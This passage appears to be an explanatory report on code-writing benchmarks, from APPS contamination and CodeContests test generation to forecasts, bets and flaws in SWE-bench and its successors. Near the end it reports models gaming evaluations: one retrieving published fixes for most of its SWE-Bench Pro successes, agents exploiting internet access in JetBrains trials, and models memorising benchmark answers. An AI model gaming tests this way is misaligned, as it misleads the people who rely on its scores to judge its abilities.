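In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched for benchmark problems in the training data of StarCoder, an open model for writing code. Software flagged pairs of similar texts, and two people reviewed each pair. The team confirmed that 108 APPS problems had leaked. The paper reports this as 10.8% of the dataset, but 108 of 10,000 problems is 1.08%. Much of the overlap came from repositories of solutions to problems on LeetCode, a site for interview practice.

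StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems in one attempt and 0.9% of the others. This nearly fivefold difference is weaker evidence than it seems. At most 108 test problems had leaked, so 4.4% is fewer than five problems. The leaked problems may also have been easier, since Zhou and colleagues did not match the two groups by difficulty. Even if all 108 were in the test half, they would have raised StarCoder-7B's overall score only from 0.9% to about 1.0%.

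Contamination could be much worse in later models. The search covered only StarCoder's Python files, so it would have missed solutions in other languages, and text matching can miss solutions written differently. Many developers do not disclose their training data, so the same check can't be run on their models. Later datasets such as CodeContests also make contamination more likely, because the CodeContests training set shares problems with the APPS test half. Li and colleagues left that training set out when they tested AlphaCode on APPS. A team that trains on CodeContests without removing the shared problems will get an inflated APPS score.

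### More tests and a split by date

DeepMind built CodeContests to address both false positives and contamination. To create more tests, Li and colleagues made small changes to existing inputs, such as raising a number by one or swapping characters in a string. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer.

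The average number of tests rose from 12.4 to 203.7 per problem. In hand checks of 50 solved problems, the share of false positives fell from 62% to 4%. This was a harder trial than the one on APPS, because the model had a million attempts per problem instead of 10,000. The new tests did less to catch slow programs. The share of passing programs that were wrong or too slow fell from 88% to 46%, so 42% of those that passed the new tests were correct but too slow.

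Generated tests can also miss wrong programs. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 9,347 wrong programs with varied errors, excluding those that failed almost every test. The best method they tried for generating tests with language models caught only about 60% of the programs in this set. Ordinary wrong programs would be easier to catch, but a strong model's mistakes may be closer to these difficult ones.

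New tests can also reject correct programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), adding generated tests lowered the pass rate of supposedly correct solutions on 134 of 257 problems, and by more than 50 percentage points on 20 of them. The team measured this before filtering out bad tests. Some of the "correct" solutions were mislabelled, and some problems had several valid outputs. CodeContests has some protection against such tests because it requires 30 solutions to agree.

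To limit contamination, Li and colleagues split the problems by date. All the training data, including the code from GitHub, was public by July 14, 2021. The validation problems appeared after that date, and the test problems from late September on.

Splitting problems by date matters because a solution to a training problem can also solve a validation problem. In one experiment, one solution from each training problem was tried on the validation problems. These solutions solved 4.1% of the validation problems when the split was random and none when it was by date. APPS does not split its problems by date.

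The protection lasts only while a model's training data is older than the test problems. Training data with web pages from 2022 could include every problem in CodeContests, along with published solutions.

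## How APPS was used to forecast AI progress, and what replaced it

Hendrycks and colleagues built APPS partly to track how well models could write code and to gain some foresight about later models. They warned that such models might one day automate programmers' jobs or produce malicious programs. Contest problems involve neither paid work nor attacks on computers, so APPS could only measure a skill that both might depend on. Forecasters still used it because it gave them a number with a published definition.

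### Forecasts on Metaculus

On June 18, 2021, about a month after the release of APPS, the forecasting website Metaculus asked its users when an AI would first solve more than 80% of the competition-level problems with a single attempt at each. The models Hendrycks and colleagues had tested solved none of these problems. By March 2025, 139 people had made forecasts. Their combined median was 2027, with a 50% chance that an AI would reach the threshold from 2025 to 2029.

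Metaculus also collected forecasts of the best top-1 accuracy on the introductory problems for the years 2022 to 2025. For one of those years, the median forecast was 11.9%, with the middle half of the distribution running from 6.5% to 19.5%. The recorded result was 7.08%. The forecasters, who numbered fewer than ten, appear to have been too optimistic.

The 7.08% figure is exactly CodeRL's single-attempt score on introductory problems. The CodeRL team had also published a score of 17.17% in July 2022, reached by generating many programs and filtering them on the example tests. Top-1 accuracy normally means one attempt, so Metaculus evidently left the higher score out. The year was very probably 2022. But code-davinci-002 had a higher single-attempt score published that year, solving 27.2% of the introductory problems in the CodeT experiments. Metaculus may have fixed the result before that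 score appeared, or overlooked it. Against 27.2%, the same forecasts were too pessimistic.

By March 2025 Metaculus showed 91.6% for the question, presumably the forecast for its last year. That is close to the 87.2% that LPW had reached on a small sample.

### A bet against short timelines

In April 2022 a user of the forum LessWrong estimated that AI had a more than 30% chance of reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called this "strongly overstated" in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and a "timeline" is an estimate of when it will arrive.

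The two men listed seven events and bet that no more than one of them would happen by a deadline:

- a score above 80% on competition-level APPS problems, in top-1 strict accuracy
- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems, without a calculator
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
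- a training run using more than 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or hardware worth $1 billion
- a robot that reliably washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks a cabinet at about human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

To count toward the APPS condition, a score had to appear in a public document. Barnett and Besiroglu excluded results that broke the original paper's rules or came from a model trained on test problems.

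The original post's author retracted it, commenting that the MMLU and APPS conditions were the only ones that seemed likely to be met in the kind of world the post had imagined. Tomás B., another LessWrong user, took the bet with a deadline of January 1, 2026, and each side staked $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took a second bet, with a deadline of January 1, 2030, staking $1,500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500. At those odds, Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two events would happen. Barnett expected to lose this bet, but he and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of being right to justify taking it.

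One commenter objected that these terms did not contradict the original claim, since someone who gives short timelines a 30% chance can reasonably refuse a bet that makes sense only at 75% or higher. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should give them much more than a 30% chance. The objection seems right about the 2030 bet, but the even-odds bet for 2026 was a better test of the disagreement.

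Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu on December 23, both well before the first deadline. Barnett conceded because he expected to lose, not because two of the events had already happened.

Barnett's retrospective is mostly about the benchmarks. He had relied on other people's statements that MATH was difficult. When he downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed no real mathematical insight. The previous best score on MATH, 6.9%, had come from a fine-tuned GPT-2, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. The first APPS scores had the same weakness. He wrote that the AlphaCode paper had shown APPS to be "pretty bad", because wrong programs could pass every test, and that he had missed this when he made the bet. The only prediction he still defended was the one about the dishwashing robot.

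False positives make a threshold easier to reach, so they gave Barnett good reason to expect to lose. But no public document appears to have met the APPS condition by January 2026. LPW's 34.8% on 46 competition problems is far below 80%, and ARIADNE's later 44.67% covered all difficulty levels. Stronger models might have passed the threshold if tested on the full set of 1,000 problems. They might also have failed for reasons unrelated to ability, because APPS rejects some correct programs and nobody has measured how many. If it rejects more than a fifth of them at the competition level, a model that wrote only correct programs would still score below 80%.

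### A criterion for general AI

APPS also became part of a much broader forecast. In August 2020 Metaculus had opened a question on the date by which someone would build, test and announce a general AI system. In a copy from February 2025, the median prediction of 1,499 forecasters was April 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038.

The forecasting site Manifold runs a market on the same criteria. As Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets them out, a single system must do four things:

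- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it as a machine
- assemble a detailed model car from instructions
- average 90% on a question-and-answer dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% on every task
- score at least 90% in top-1 strict accuracy on interview-level APPS problems

Metaculus must have added the last criterion in or after May 2021, because APPS did not exist until nine months after the original question.

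The 90% threshold leaves less room for faulty tests than the 80% in the bet. It would be odd if a system met the other three criteria but failed this one because of a badly scraped answer. The rules partly allow for this, since the developers can credibly state that their system would qualify, or a panel of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The APPS criterion is probably now the least important of the four, because strong models already do well on much harder contest problems, whereas the model car criterion requires a robot.

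### Newer contest benchmarks

Two later benchmarks kept contest problems but changed how researchers collect or judge them. LiveCodeBench continually adds newly published problems and records their dates, so researchers can guard against memorized solutions by scoring a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. The earlier CodeContests benchmark had split its problems by date only once.

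Old problems can have a large effect on scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. Riddell, Ni and Cohan found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between a model's performance on the problems most similar to its training data and on the least similar ones. Some of that gap may be because common problems are also easier.

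CodeElo deals with weak tests and with the lack of a human score. It submits each program to Codeforces, where the site's own judge runs the complete hidden tests and can accept any valid answer. It then gives the model an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. In an Elo system, the chance that a contestant rated *r<sub>i</sub>* finishes ahead of a model rated *r* is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r - r_i)/400}}$$

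A contestant rated 1,500 therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of beating a model rated 1,900. Adding up every contestant's chance of beating the model gives the model's expected place, and CodeElo finds the rating at which the expected place matches the actual one.

Neither change does much to help measure the strongest models. A rating is informative only while some contestants still beat the model, and an AI system outscored every human at the 2026 IOI. The new problems are also still contest problems, with complete specifications and short solutions.

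### Benchmarks built from real software

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can change existing programs rather than solve contest problems. Its tasks come from resolved issues, which are bug reports or requests for changes, in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes on the old code and must still pass, to check that the change has not broken anything else. The model has to pass every test, as with strict accuracy on APPS.

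Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used this version for their main coding score until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks.

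Its engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests were too narrow. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests were too wide. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The tests in APPS mostly had the opposite problem, because they accepted wrong programs.

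The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. If none of these could be solved fairly, a model could fairly score at most about 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Models can exceed that limit if they have memorized the answers, and OpenAI also found evidence of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem statements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

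OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded, announced that it would track the benchmark and reported that the public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. Ganhotra reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

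Models can pass some coding tasks by looking up the answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful SWE-Bench Pro solutions. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could probably have solved most of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix without doing so. Models could not cheat this way on APPS in 2021, when they could only write text.

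By late 2026, tests with private code or larger tasks were replacing SWE-bench and its immediate successors. DeepSWE has 113 problems from private code bases, and *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, scores programs in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) against standards that open-source maintainers would apply before accepting a change. A program that fails an essential requirement gets zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

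*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had models build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. A browser agent checked the finished products against 544 test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every one. Test case average and strict accuracy on APPS differ in the same way. With an average of 32 plans per product, a model that passed each plan independently 98% of the time would complete about 52% of its builds, so 65% is not surprising. Over three releases of one model family, the share of public products that worked fully on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%.

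In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Contest skill and software work

Skill at programming contests plausibly predicts skill at software work, because both require a programmer to turn a description into working code, choose suitable data structures and handle unusual inputs. The prediction worked well for weak models. GPT-Neo failed more than 96% of the introductory problems in APPS, and no company could have trusted it to maintain a program. Models have since improved at both contests and software work, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because larger models and better training would improve both skills even if neither helped the other.

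High contest scores have been a poorer guide. OpenAI reported gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals in 2025. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By these estimates, OpenAI's agents still failed to complete most such tasks on their own, months after the company had a model that could compete with the best student programmers.

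Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but in only 25% at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Skill in programming contests did not make this second task easy, even though it is also programming. These figures are OpenAI's estimates for tasks its own staff chose to hand over, and the contest entry may have used more computing power than a researcher's agent does. Still, the differences are large, and the quick rise since March suggests that the gap between contests and work is closing.

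Skill may not carry over well even between similar software tasks. *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026), by the programming-tools company JetBrains, reports that models the company trained on benchmark tasks improved dramatically on those tasks, but the gains often did not appear on other benchmarks or on slightly different tasks in the same code. If training on one set of bug fixes does not reliably help with another, training on short contest problems is unlikely to help much more.

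JetBrains also tested models on code they could not have seen. Its benchmark for Kotlin, a programming language the company created, has 70 tasks from public projects and 30 from its own private ones. According to the Kotlin methodology page, each agent had three runs at every task, with 30 minutes for each. JetBrains cut off internet access for the public tasks after agents in early trials had exploited it. The overall scores below come from the Kotlin (2026) leaderboard of November 20, and the private scores come from a Russian news article, *Думали, чем дороже ИИ, тем лучше он пишет код?* (Antipov, 2026). Antipov also gives the public scores for the two Claude models. The public scores for the other two models are calculated from their overall and private scores.

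| Agent and model | All tasks (%) | Public code (%) | Private code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 75.3 | 84.8 | 53.3 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 73.7 | 86.2 | 44.4 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7 | 71.5 | 58.9 |
| Antigravity CLI, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.7 | 63.9 | 60.0 |

Both Claude models did far worse on private code. They may have seen the public projects in training, perhaps with the fixes. The type of task may also explain the drop, since all 30 private tasks concern backend code (code that runs on a server), compared with 20 of the 70 public ones. But if the private tasks were simply harder, Gemini 3.8 Flash should also have dropped sharply, and it lost only about four points.

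The models' ranking on private code means much less, because Gemini leads Opus 5.5 by only two tasks out of 30 and the best private scores among 13 setups will include some luck. Opus's 31-point fall is too large to be explained by chance alone. JetBrains plans to check whether the models were reproducing fixes they had memorized.
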